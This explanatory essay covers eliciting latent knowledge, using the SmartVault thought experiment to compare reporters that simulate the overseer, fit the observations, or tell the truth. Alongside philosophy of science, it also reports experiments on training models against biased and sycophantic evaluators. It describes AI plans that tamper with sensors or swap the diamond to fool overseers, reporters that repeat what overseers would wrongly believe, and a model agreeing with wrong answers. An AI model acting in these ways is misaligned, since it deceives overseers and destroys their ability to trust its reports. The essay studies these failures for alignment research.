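# Human-simulating, empirically adequate and truthful AI reporters

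## What a reporter is and three things it could be trained to say

In AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems do what their designers intend, a reporter is a model trained to answer questions about a situation that another model has analysed. The term comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to state what it has worked out about the world when nobody can check the answer.

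People train a reporter on questions paired with answers they believe are right. They may not have such answers for hard questions, so how the reporter handles those depends on what it learned from the easy ones. It may have learned to predict what its trainers would conclude, to give any answer that fits the observations, or to state how the world actually is. All three can produce a perfect score on the easy questions, so the score doesn't show which one the reporter learned.

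### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses an invented security system to explain the problem. The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that no person could operate it well, so an AI operates it while its owners watch the room through a camera.

The AI picks its actions by search. It relies on a predictor, a model that takes in the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People judge how good the forecasts look, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the search selects actions whose forecast scores well. Nobody has to understand the actions themselves, which is useful because the best defence against a clever burglar may be too complicated for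 a person to follow. It is also dangerous, because a plan that swaps the diamond for a copy, or hangs a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, leads to the same reassuring video as a plan that keeps the diamond safe.

Christiano and colleagues argue that in such a case the predictor in some sense knows about the tampering. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after the real one has left the room, the predictor must have taken the picture or the copy into account somewhere in its computation. They offer no formal definition of knowledge, and rely on examples where they think it is hard to deny that the predictor knows. The owners, however, have no way to get this information out of the predictor. The proposal is therefore to add a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still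 on the pedestal?" If the answer is "no", the owners can reject the plan without finding out how the theft would have worked.

The reporter is trained to imitate written answers, called labels, which are supplied by the judgments of a person or process called the overseer. The simplest training plan that Christiano and colleagues consider uses only easy scenes, in which a weak AI runs the vault, people can follow everything it does, and any tampering is crude enough to be obvious. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI takes over. They find this plausible at first sight, since the predictor already understands the scene and the reporter might only need to put the result into words. But every label is an overseer's judgment of a scene that the overseer understood, and the owners want to use the reporter on scenes that the overseer doesn't understand.

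The questions that matter are therefore about the hidden state, meaning facts about the world that the overseer does not directly observe. Whether a fact is hidden depends on who is asking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the planet Neptune. Astronomers had inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it stayed hidden from all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846.

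### Three targets

To distinguish the targets, let W be the world as it is, including where the diamond actually is. Let O be everything the vault's instruments record: the video, the door log, and the reading of a scale under the pedestal. E is the part of O that the overseer sees, and J is how the overseer gets from evidence to a judgment, including any carelessness or false beliefs. The vault's plan of action is not part of O, but the predictor receives it as an input and can therefore represent a theft that no instrument records.

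- The **human simulator** answers J(E): what the overseer would conclude from the evidence, mistakes included.
- The **empirically adequate reporter** gives an answer that is true in some world that would produce the same O.
- The **truthful reporter** gives the answer that is true in W.

The term "human simulator" comes from ELK. Christiano and colleagues contrast it with the reporter they want, the direct translator, which translates the predictor's internal account of events into human terms. The direct translator answers with what the human "should believe", while the human simulator answers with what the human "would believe" after watching the video. They credit earlier versions of the contrast to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* and to a previous post by Christiano. Friedl and colleagues widen the term to "evaluation simulator", because the process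 that grades the answers need not be a person. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under several strengths of oversight, still uses the original pair to introduce ELK.

The second target is modeled on constructive empiricism, a position in the philosophy of science that Bas van Fraassen argued for in *The Scientific Image* (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Constructive Empiricism*, the view is that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, which roughly means that what they imply about observable things is true. Somebody who accepts a theory of electrons has to believe that the observable phenomena fit the theory, but doesn't have to believe in the electrons. If an AI's answer takes the place of the theory and the vault's records take the place of the phenomena, the result is a reporter whose answers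 only need to fit the records. This is the simplest form of the idea and is weaker than van Fraassen's, which covers everything observable, whether or not anyone has recorded it. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) also applies constructive empiricism to AI, but uses it to set requirements for the explanations that people construct of opaque models, rather than for the models' own answers to questions.

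Many different worlds could produce the same record. Christiano and colleagues list some of them for a camera that seems to show safe and happy people. The data may not be coming from the camera, or the camera may be pointed at a moving picture. It may be filming automata, actors who have learned to look happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. ELK's central requirement is that the reporter should let its users tell the ordinary history from all of these, though it may leave out how the extraordinary one came about. A reporter that only has to fit the record could describe any of these cases as the ordinary one, so it doesn't meet the requirement.

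The third target is the truthful reporter. The direct translator is a truthful reporter as long as the predictor's account is correct. When the account is wrong, the translator repeats the error. An **honest reporter** states whatever its own model assigns the highest probability, so the translator's answers are then honest but not truthful.

### Six days at the vault

Suppose somebody asks each reporter "Is the diamond there?" on six different days. In the SmartVault the question would be about a forecast, but the cases are easier to follow as past events.

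| Case | What happened | Human simulator | Empirically adequate reporter | Truthful reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary day | The diamond is on its pedestal and the video shows it there. | Yes | Yes or no | Yes |
| 2. Missed glitch | A thief put a false picture in front of the camera and took the diamond. The picture tears for a few frames and the bare pedestal shows. The overseer watches the video and doesn't notice. | Yes | No | No |
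| 3. Unread log | The video looks normal. The door log has the diamond's security tag leaving the building, but the overseer never reads the log. | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Perfect fake | The vault's own plan replaced the diamond with a copy that no instrument can tell from the original. | Yes | Yes or no | No |
| 5. False alarm | Glare on the lens hides the diamond and the overseer concludes that a thief has it. | No | Yes or no | Yes |
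| 6. Theft that fools the predictor | A thief swapped the diamond by a trick that leaves no trace and that the predictor's model doesn't cover. | Yes | Yes or no | No |

The "yes or no" for the ordinary day is probably the surprising entry, and it follows from case 4. If a perfect fake leaves the same record as a real diamond, the two days have the same O, so any answer that fits the record on one day fits it on the other. Only the labels, which are "yes", keep an empirically adequate reporter from answering "no" on ordinary days. If its answer depends only on O, it must then also answer "yes" to the perfect fake, as the human simulator does.

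Its answer might depend on something other than O, but that doesn't necessarily help. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for solutions to ELK, and its *ELK prize results* discusses a pair of worlds much like cases 1 and 4. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, while the direct translator's answer depends on whether the diamond has been taken. Some contestants therefore proposed rewarding reporters for giving more variable answers. ARC replied that a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a possible world consistent with the observations. Its answers would vary between the two worlds and always fit the observations, but they would be unrelated to whether anyone had taken the diamond. This reporter is close to the second target but not identical to it, because it chooses among the worlds that a human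 would consider possible, in proportion to how likely the human would find them.

A true answer is always consistent with O, because W is itself one of the worlds that would produce O. The truthful reporter's answer is therefore among those open to the empirically adequate reporter in every row. The overseer's conclusion can conflict with O, and in cases 2 and 3 the human simulator gives an answer that the record as a whole rules out. The overseer goes wrong in case 2 because J misses evidence that is in E, and in case 3 because the evidence never gets from O into E.

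The plain "no" in those two rows depends on stipulating that the torn picture and the departing tag are incompatible with a diamond on the pedestal. But a freak camera fault might show a bare pedestal for a few frames, or the thief might have taken the tag and left the stone. If worlds like that count, every answer in the column becomes "yes or no" and the target excludes nothing. So "some world" has to mean something like one where the instruments work roughly as people think they do, and the definition doesn't settle how much strangeness to allow.

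More sensors and more careful people would help with some of the cases in the table. An attentive overseer would catch the glitch, and someone who reads the log would catch the theft in case 3. A new sensor that can detect the copy would turn case 4 into a case like 2 or 3. Christiano and colleagues think such precautions are worth taking but don't want to depend on them. The precautions may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, as case 4 assumes the sensors have, and having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owners' own vault seems unstable to them.

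The table includes a false alarm because overseers also sometimes wrongly conclude that the diamond is gone. A human simulator would copy that error, and the owners would reject a plan that kept the diamond safe. The record can't correct the error, because a video spoiled by glare fits a real diamond and a perfect fake equally well. Once perfect fakes are possible, a record can show that the diamond is gone but not that it is still there, so no row of the fourth column contains a plain "yes".

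In the first five cases the predictor's account of events is right, so an honest reporter would give the same answers as a truthful one. In case 6 the diamond is gone but the predictor's model still puts it on the pedestal, so an honest reporter would wrongly answer "yes". Christiano and colleagues allow for this when they imagine a human operator who invents a trick and then writes the label for it. If the trick also fools the AI, the direct translator answers wrongly and the training penalises it.

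Friedl and colleagues use a football referee ruling on offside to separate two ways an honest answer can be false. In the first, the referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they flag wrongly and he follows them, his call is honest but false, and nobody in his position could have done better. In the second, the linesmen are always right, but the referee believes they have taken bribes and overrules them. His call is honest but false because he is wrong about the linesmen. Case 6 in the table is mostly of the first sort, because the thief left nothing for anyone to find. If the thief had left a trace and the predictor had misread it, an honest reporter would still answer "yes", while the empirically adequate reporter would have to answer "no". Whether an answer fits the record does not depend on whether any model can work it out.

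## The human simulator: predicting the overseer's conclusion

A human simulator needs a model of how the overseer reasons, but it can ignore most of what the predictor has inferred about the vault. To show how such a reporter could work, Christiano and colleagues suppose the predictor and the overseer both reason with Bayes nets.

A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows running from each variable to the ones that depend on it. Each node has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Inference means using the rules of probability to compute updated probabilities for all the other nodes once the values of some are known.

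The predictor's net has nodes for the video so far, the planned actions and the future video. The nodes in between can stand for anything from the voltage on a wire to the presence of the diamond. To make a forecast, the predictor sets the video so far and the actions to their known values, infers the rest and outputs the future video. If the forecast depends on tampering, some of the nodes in between must reflect that tampering.

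The overseer's net differs from the predictor's and has nodes for things like thieves and diamonds. The human simulator takes only the video so far, the actions and the forecast video from the predictor. It enters them into a copy of the overseer's net, runs the inference there and reads off the answer. The direct translator would instead use the predictor's nodes, including those that reflect tampering, to work out the value of each of the overseer's nodes. The overseer in ELK also sees the list of actions, A, so the simulator's target is strictly J(E, A) rather than J(E). The list helps only while the plan is simple enough for the overseer to follow.

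Some invented numbers show how far apart the two nets can be. Suppose the overseer thinks that thieves take the diamond on one day in a thousand, that one thief in ten leaves a convincing picture behind, and that a safe diamond always looks safe. After a reassuring video, the overseer's probability that the diamond is gone is

$$P(\text{gone} \mid \text{looks safe}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.1}{0.001 \times 0.1 + 0.999 \times 1} \approx 0.0001.$$

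Suppose the vault's plan is to swap the diamond for a copy through a series of actions that the overseer can't follow. The predictor can model them and gives a probability of 0.99 that the diamond will be gone. The human simulator uses the forecast video, which looks fine, instead of that probability, and answers with 99.99% confidence that the diamond is there.

The human simulator makes no mistakes on the easy training scenes. But once a stronger AI finds plans that fool the overseer, the search again gives those plans high scores, as it did before anyone added a reporter.

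Real predictors and people don't reason with a single tidy Bayes net, and Christiano and colleagues agree that a trained model would be much messier. They use the simple case because they want a training method that never fails, so one conceivable failure is enough to reject a method. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make it easier to train an honest reporter.

### The case for predicting the overseer

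There are good reasons to choose the human simulator as a target, even though it sounds like a defect. One is that the labels record what a person concluded after watching a video, so a model that predicts those conclusions is doing what it was trained to do. Christiano and colleagues concede that the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels".

Developers can also score how well a reporter predicts the overseer. However hard a new scene is, they can show it to the overseer and compare the overseer's answer with the reporter's. To score whether a reporter is truthful about a hard scene, they would need to know the hidden state. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an AI that answers questions about weather reports. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine, so the developers can't make the reward depend directly on whether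 the sun was shining, only on somebody's best guess. In the paper's formal model, the reward is 1 if the answer matches the value that the evaluator's evidence makes most probable and 0 otherwise, so a perfect evaluation simulator always gets a reward of 1.

Predicting the overseer's conclusion also avoids two difficult philosophical problems, because what the overseer would conclude is an ordinary fact about the overseer. The first problem is that whether an answer is honest depends on the AI's own beliefs, and Friedl and colleagues note that developers may not have access to them. The second is that Christiano and colleagues can't say precisely what the direct translator's functions should do, or even why such functions should exist.

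Predicting the overseer's conclusion would be of little use if overseers were often wrong, so the case for this target depends on how good an overseer could become. In the SmartVault notation, J(E, A) gets closer to the truth as the evidence grows and the reasoning improves. Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result for AI systems, showing that in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent that is in a position to work out the answer will always guess correctly. If the same holds for overseers, simulating an ideal overseer and telling the truth produce identical answers, and there is little reason to insist on a truthful reporter.

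Christiano and colleagues themselves use an idealised judge to define what a powerful AI should aim for without asking today's humans to evaluate the distant future. In their sketch, a person chooses a delegate, usually a version of themselves from the next day. That delegate chooses another, and the chain continues until it reaches someone wise enough to judge what the AI is doing. A defender of the human simulator might hope to use the same chain to settle questions of fact.

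I don't think the chain can be borrowed in this way, because it only works if ELK has already been solved. 

Each delegate learns about the possible futures by questioning an honest reporter. Without one, the delegates would judge from the videos, and they might hand over to somebody who only appears safe and sane.

An overseer who is right about almost everything may still not be good enough when an AI searches for plans that look good. Suppose the overseer would overrate one plan in a million, and the vault compares ten million plans. The overseer would then overrate about ten of them. If keeping the diamond safe is hard and faking its presence is easy, those ten may well get the highest scores. An error rate measured on ordinary scenes would then be a poor guide to whether the overseer is right about the plan the vault carries out.

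### Better overseers and better-informed simulators

Christiano and colleagues test how far better overseers could help. For each of three such overseers, they ask whether a simulator could fit all the labels and still miss some tampering. The simulator only has to be conceivable, so the exercise shows what could go wrong, not how likely it is.

A trusted person could operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching the video, and then write the labels, rather than labelling only what the video shows. Suppose the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a human could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An equally clever observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer would give the same wrong answer and lose points, because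 the operator's label is correct.

A better simulator still uses human concepts and knowledge, but it searches them more thoroughly than any one person would, like an observer who checks for all hundred vulnerabilities. Perfect inference would take too much computation, so Christiano and colleagues assume only that the reporter does the best inference it can. They argue that this is enough to match the direct translator on the training scenes. If the predictor correctly forecast that the video would look normal, it must have identified the vulnerability, and a reporter that does equally good inference should find it too. If the predictor missed the vulnerability, the direct translator also gets the answer wrong.

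This simulator fails when the tampering depends on something no human knows. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through a property of transistors that physicists haven't discovered. Checking every vulnerability humans can think of wouldn't reveal it. Simulating the operator wouldn't help either, because a human operator who carried out those actions would probably have found them by accident and would be as surprised as the observer.

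If the overseer doesn't know enough, AI assistants could help them learn more. Proposals for doing this safely include debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling. Roughly, they break a task into smaller and smaller parts until a person can judge each part directly. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work and that the assistants honestly explain what they discover. An operator who has learned the new transistor physics can then stage the attack and label it correctly, and a reporter limited to the old human knowledge will get it wrong.

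The remaining difficulty is that humans and their assistants may need more computation than the predictor did to learn what it knows. The predictor learned through gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. Humans and their assistants learn through hypotheses, experiments and explanations. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might take far more computation to train. ELK calls for a solution that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the original AI, since developers might otherwise skip it. Within that limit, a reporter could simulate the best-informed overseer that the assistants can produce, fit every label, and still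 miss an attack that depends on knowledge only the predictor has.

This counterexample is more conjectural than the previous one. It assumes that science takes more resources than gradient descent to acquire some knowledge relevant to the vault, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that someone might show this assumption is false. The counterexample would also be less of a problem for a developer willing to pay for much more science.

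**The overseer who adopts the best available model.** Instead of doing science, humans might let gradient descent improve their picture of the world. A speculative method called imitative generalization would search through possible changes to the human Bayes net. It would estimate what a person who accepted each change would predict, then keep the change that led to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes the person finds implausible. If this worked, the overseer would know whatever could be learned with the available computation, and a simulator limited to what humans had learned through science would get some labels wrong.

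The best predictive model may have no node for "diamond" or "robber", or it may keep the node but change what it means, which is worse if nobody notices. With this ontology mismatch, the overseer has excellent forecasts of the video but no obvious way to label anything else. Christiano and colleagues compare it to receiving the source code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it. Finding the people and objects in the code might take only a few years, because the right match could be obvious once somebody found it. But they don't have a general procedure for recognising the right match, and without one, a search for a reporter might again find a simulator, this time of the best overseer whose model humans can still understand.

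Each improvement makes the simulator better. A reporter that simulates an overseer with AI assistants would catch every trick in the table of six days that such an overseer could catch, and many tricks outside the table. Christiano and colleagues describe some people who are optimistic about alignment and expect this to be enough for a while. These people would use only AI systems whose work people can still check in pieces, and have those systems help to solve the harder problem. The three counterexamples suggest that this plan has a limit, and that the labels wouldn't show when an AI had passed it, but they don't refute the plan.

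A theorem by Friedl and colleagues generalises this limit. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make one in some situation outside it. If the training method doesn't favour any of the highly capable agents that do equally well in training over the others, it may produce an evaluation simulator. Their example is an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. Predicting whether the code works and predicting what the engineer would say both earn a perfect score in training, and they differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. A better engineer would miss fewer faults, but the theorem applies as long as there are any the engineer would miss. It shows only that the simulator is a possible result. Which reporter training produces also depends on whether the labels contain errors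 and on anything else that favours one model over another, such as a penalty on complexity.

### Asking for a better overseer than any in the training data

The three strategies above all try to improve the overseer who supplies the labels. Alec Harris and three co-authors instead propose leaving the overseers as they are and describing them to the model. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, each training example comes with a short description of how somebody will evaluate the answer, including any faults in the evaluation. When the model is in use, its developers replace this with a description of an ideal evaluator who never appeared in training. In an online post, *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, the team says it aims for behaviour that is more aligned than developers can train for directly.

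The reasoning behind the method is that it's easier to describe accurately how one gives feedback than to give feedback that accurately reflects what one wants. A developer may be unable to remove an evaluator's bias but still able to describe it. If the model learns to connect the bias with that description, changing the description might remove the bias.

The first experiment was about political bias. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on answers that another AI had written from four political standpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The answers served requests from their own side well and requests from the other side badly. One version was trained without descriptions of the standpoints, one with the correct descriptions, and one with the descriptions shuffled. They then tested the models on 1,350 new pairs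 of requests, using a description of an unbiased evaluator. A third AI judged whether the two answers in each pair served both sides equally well.

With correct descriptions, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the model without descriptions and 49.4% for the one with shuffled descriptions. The shuffled result shows that adding a request for fairness to the prompt wasn't enough and that the descriptions had to match the training answers. But the original model, before any of this training, scored 82.0% with the same request. Training on the biased answers lowered the score by about 32 points, and the descriptions recovered 15 of them. Harris and colleagues reply that the original model had never seen the biased data, so its score doesn't show whether the method can overcome such data. The original model also refused requests much more often. Still, its score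 suggests that the model could already write balanced answers and that the descriptions only preserved some of that ability. The researchers treat the figures as showing only the direction of the effect, because the AI that judged the answers was closely related to the one that wrote the training data.

The second experiment is closer to a reporter's problem, because its questions have true answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small language model, was given a one-digit addition problem and a user's proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The reward depended on a number s that represented how much the evaluator liked agreement.

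| The user's answer is | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, which the description expressed as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%. The test used a level of 0%. Wrong agreement fell from 47.9% without descriptions to 21.6% with them, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These are averages over nine training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The model learned to follow the description closely in six runs but kept the original model's habit of agreeing in the other three.

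That habit was strong. The original model had 47.4% wrong agreement and 52.6% accuracy. These add up to 100%, so the first figure is probably a share of all the sums. If so, the model accepted nearly every wrong answer, since about half of the sums had one. The six successful runs therefore made a real change, but the reward table makes it less surprising. When a user's answer is wrong, the model earns a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, so telling the truth already earns more whenever s is below 1. That was true in about half of the training examples, whose descriptions gave the lower suggestibility levels. Asking for 0% suggestibility extended a pattern that the model had already been rewarded for following.

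The comparison model's task was harder than it may seem, because without a description it couldn't tell what s was. The average value of s was 1, so agreeing with a wrong answer earned as much reward on average as rejecting it, and training gave the model almost no reason to stop agreeing. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use a description to sort good feedback from bad, but not that a description can get a model to report a truth that none of the training evaluators rewarded.

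### Truth or a better judge

Applied to the SmartVault, the method would attach to each label a description of its source (an observer, an operator or an operator with AI assistants). The owners would then ask for the answer that an overseer better than all of these would give. The answer they got would depend on how the reporter interpreted the request.

The reporter might simulate a very careful person with the same video and the same list of actions. Such a person would catch the torn picture in the second case of the table, but not the perfect fake in the fourth. An evaluator with a suggestibility of 0% won't be swayed by what the owners hope to hear, but can still be fooled by a copy, because removing one fault from a judge doesn't remove the others. In an online discussion, Harris suggests that developers could ask a model to follow its constitution, the document that sets out how it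 should behave, as judged by a team of alignment researchers. The researchers would probably be better judges than the people who supplied the training labels, but they make mistakes too, and a model that predicts their verdict would predict those mistakes.

The owners could instead describe an evaluator who knows everything that happened in the vault. To simulate that evaluator, the reporter would have to get the facts from the predictor's own account, the only available source. It would then be doing the same work as the direct translator and would give the same answers. But no training label came from such an evaluator, so a reporter that had learned to combine human inference with various human faults could interpret the description as a human who has no faults but sees only the usual evidence.

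Harris and colleagues discuss a related worry that a model might use a description only to identify which real evaluator it is dealing with, and then discount a description that fits no real evaluator. They expect the model to take the description at face value to some extent, since it is often the best information available about how an answer will be judged, but they are uncertain and say the problem needs more attention.

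Their experiments can't settle this, because the sums contain no hidden state. A more informative test would use questions that fool every training evaluator in the same way but that the model has the information to answer correctly. If a description of an all-knowing evaluator produced correct answers to these questions, those answers could not have come from simulating the training evaluators.

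## The empirically adequate reporter: fitting every observation

A reporter could avoid copying the overseer's mistakes by fitting its answers to the records rather than to anyone's interpretation of them. How much that helps depends on which observations the answers have to fit, and van Fraassen's constructive empiricism requires much more than fitting the vault's records.

### What science aims at

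In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen argues against scientific realism, the view that science aims at a literally true account of the world and that accepting a theory means believing it is true. He holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories that are true about observable things, and that accepting a theory means believing it is empirically adequate.

He agrees with realists about what theories mean. He thinks a theory of electrons is true only if electrons exist, and isn't just a convenient way to talk about instrument readings. But he also thinks the theory could do everything scientists need it to do even if there were no electrons.

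His more exact definition treats a theory as a family of models, which are mathematical structures that each describe a way the world could be. Some parts of each model represent observable things. The theory is empirically adequate if at least one of its models fits all the observable phenomena that actually occur. Norton's (2023) draft chapter *Constructive Empiricism* gives the example of mass. In theory, a mass can be any positive real number, including π, but a measurement always gives a fraction such as 314/100. The readings fit inside the model, so a person can accept the theory without believing that any object has a mass of exactly π.

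Accepting a theory also involves a commitment to keep using it to design experiments and explain new results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who accept a theory will answer questions as if they fully believed it. A physicist who believes the theory and one who merely accepts it will both say "yes" when asked whether a current consists of electrons. The vault's owners would have the same trouble telling an empirically adequate reporter from a truthful one, because an answer that only has to fit the observations can be worded the same as one that has to be true.

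A good reason to accept a theory isn't always a good reason to believe it. Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, imagines someone who believes in angels only because the idea is comforting. This is a bad reason, since comfort doesn't make angels more likely to exist. He says the same about believing a theory because it is simple or explains a lot, although he thinks these are good reasons to make it part of accepted science.

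People who accept this view can still believe in electrons, because it concerns what counts as success in science, and individuals may believe more than success requires. Dellsén points out in *Expanding the Empirical Realm* (2024) that the view implies nothing about what people can or can't know. Mohler and Monton add in *Notes to Constructive Empiricism* (2025) that van Fraassen allows science to have other aims, as long as truth about the unobservable isn't one of them.

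### The argument from risk

Believing that a theory is empirically adequate already goes beyond the evidence, since nobody will ever measure everything. A realist may feel that anyone who has gone that far might as well believe the theory is true. Van Fraassen answers that epistemology has no principle that one might as well "hang for a sheep as for a lamb". A true theory is always empirically adequate, so for any theory H,

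$$P(H \text{ is true}) \le P(H \text{ is empirically adequate}),$$

and the person who believes that H is true can be wrong in more ways.

Experience can't test the extra belief separately either. Any observation that shows H to be false must conflict with what H implies about observable things, so it also shows that H isn't empirically adequate. In a passage that Baker (2017) quotes, van Fraassen concludes that the extra opinion is "not additionally vulnerable". If people who believe in electrons are making an extra mistake, no experience could expose it, so he says that the greater risk they seem to take is illusory, as is the richer picture of the world they seem to get in return.

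The argument doesn't show that believers are irrational. Van Fraassen grants that not believing also has a downside, since it can mean losing a worthwhile way of seeing the world. He respects people who believe more than science requires and defends the rationality of those who don't. Votsis (2025) says in *Grounded empiricism* that since the early 2000s van Fraassen has no longer tried to prove that his view is superior to realism, but only that it is rationally coherent.

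### Why theories succeed

The main realist reply appeals to the success of science. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If there are no electrons, it seems an extraordinary coincidence that predictions based on theories about electrons keep coming true.

Van Fraassen answers with an analogy to Darwinian selection. Theories compete, and scientists drop the ones that predict badly, so the survivors predict well. A theory has to capture regularities in what people observe to survive, and a false theory can do that. Newton's theory of gravitation explained the tides and Bohr's model of the atom explained the hydrogen spectrum, though van Fraassen notes that nobody now thinks either is true.

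His answer applies almost unchanged to a trained reporter. Gradient descent selects for low error on the training data. A reporter that makes no errors there has captured the regularities in the data, and its success would be no miracle even if it weren't truthful.

Success on new tests is harder for van Fraassen to explain. Selection explains why theories pass the tests that scientists have already run, but a realist can ask why they so often pass tests that nobody had thought of. Truth isn't the only possible explanation, since an empirically adequate theory would pass them too, but passing old tests doesn't guarantee empirical adequacy either. Van Fraassen doesn't think there has to be a deeper explanation. He rejects inference to the best explanation, the rule that people should believe the best explanation they have, partly because all the explanations they have thought of may be bad.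 The vault's owners may find this hard to accept, since they need a reason to expect a reporter that did well on easy scenes to do well on hard ones.

### Three strengths of fit

If the reporter's answers take the place of a theory, "fitting the observations" could mean at least three things:

- **Fit with the training record.** The answers are consistent with T, everything the sensors recorded in the training scenes.
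- **Fit with every sensor record.** The answers are consistent with R, everything the sensors will ever record. This includes scenes after training and readings from sensors that nobody has installed yet.
- **Truth about everything observable.** The answers are right about P, all the observable things and events that actually occur, whether or not anyone records them.

For any set of facts S, let W(S) be the possible worlds in which those facts hold, leaving out worlds with freak instrument faults. An answer fits S if it is true in at least one world in W(S). A person can look at a video or read a dial, so sensor records are themselves observable. T is therefore part of R, and R is part of P. The more facts a world has to match, the fewer worlds are left:

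$$W(P) \subseteq W(R) \subseteq W(T).$$

If the question is about something observable, P already contains the fact that answers it. The question then has the same answer, the true one, in every world in W(P), so an answer meets the strongest standard exactly when it is true.

The table of six days used a standard between the first two. It required fitting everything the vault recorded on the day in question, whether or not that day was in the training data, but nothing recorded later.

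Van Fraassen's definition also requires a single model that fits all the phenomena, so the reporter's answers must all be true in the same possible world. A reporter might tell one owner that the diamond is on the pedestal and another that the pedestal is empty. Each answer could fit the video, but they can't both be true in the same world.

Philosophers call it underdetermination when evidence fits more than one theory, and it arises here at every step. The philosopher Gideon Rosen observed that present evidence doesn't favour "this theory fits everything observable" over "this theory fits everything observed so far". Likewise, a perfect score on the training record doesn't favour a reporter that will fit every future record over one that stops fitting tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises van Fraassen's followers not to base their case on underdetermination, because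 if it made belief in electrons irrational, it would make belief in empirical adequacy irrational too. Van Fraassen thinks people may rationally believe more than their evidence establishes.

Fitting every sensor record is an attractive target for an AI. Developers could test the reporter by hiding one sensor from it, asking what that sensor recorded and checking the answer, without anyone having to understand the scene. The reporter would correct the overseer about the glitch they missed and the log they didn't read. It also wouldn't have to determine what produced the records, so an ontology mismatch would cause less trouble. But this may not be enough for owners who want to keep an actual diamond.

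### The missing diamond

The three standards allow different answers when the vault swaps the diamond for a perfect copy. The table lists the answers each one allows to the question "Is the diamond there?" In all three cases, the true answer is "no" and the event happens after training.

| What happened | Fits the training record | Fits every sensor record | True of everything observable |
|---|---|---|---|
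| The vault swapped the diamond for a copy, and no sensor ever detects it. | Yes or no | Yes or no | No |
| The vault made the same swap, and a sensor installed a year later detects the copy. | Yes or no | No | No |
| The vault rearranged the stone's atoms so that it is no longer a diamond, but it hasn't moved and looks the same. No sensor ever detects the change. | Yes or no | Yes or no | Yes or no |

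The last column of the first row is correct, even though a person standing in front of the pedestal would also mistake the copy for the diamond. Anybody in the room during the swap would have seen one stone leave and another arrive, and a person who followed the real diamond could see it now. The diamond's absence from the pedestal is therefore unobserved but observable, so an answer of "yes" is false about something in P.

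Van Fraassen supports this reading in a passage of *The Scientific Image* that Norton quotes. He stresses that the phenomena are "not exhausted by those actually observed, nor even by those observed at some time", past, present or future. This rules out using as the standard either the training record or the record of everything the sensors will ever capture. *Constructive Empiricism and Anti-Realism* (1988) likewise includes things that people haven't observed "but could under the right circumstances".

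Two other passages could suggest a weaker requirement. One is the formal definition, which describes the phenomena as structures that "can be described in experimental and measurement reports". The words "can be" allow for reports that nobody has written. If the definition covered only existing reports, a fit with the sensors would be enough, but then the emphatic passage about all phenomena would make no sense.

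The other is a gloss in *Constructive Empiricism and Anti-Realism*, which describes accepting a theory as believing "that we cannot make observations that conflict with its edicts". Suppose the vault keeps the diamond somewhere else and puts it back on the pedestal whenever a person comes near. Nobody could ever observe the pedestal empty, so by this gloss "yes" might always be acceptable. But van Fraassen calls a thing observable if there are circumstances in which we would observe it if it were present to us. A diamond meets that condition even if the vault never lets anyone near it while it is away from the pedestal, so by his definition "yes" is false whenever the pedestal is empty.

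Van Fraassen's later writing on images does not support agnosticism about the diamond behind the video, though a defender of the weaker standards might cite it. He proposes that people think of microscopes as engines that create new things to look at, rather than as windows onto a hidden world. The viewer sees an image and may remain agnostic about whether there is a paramecium behind it. But van Fraassen contrasts the paramecium with a tree reflected in water. A person can look at both the tree and its reflection and check how they line up, whereas nobody can see a paramecium without an instrument. The diamond is like the tree because its owners can walk into the vault and look at it.

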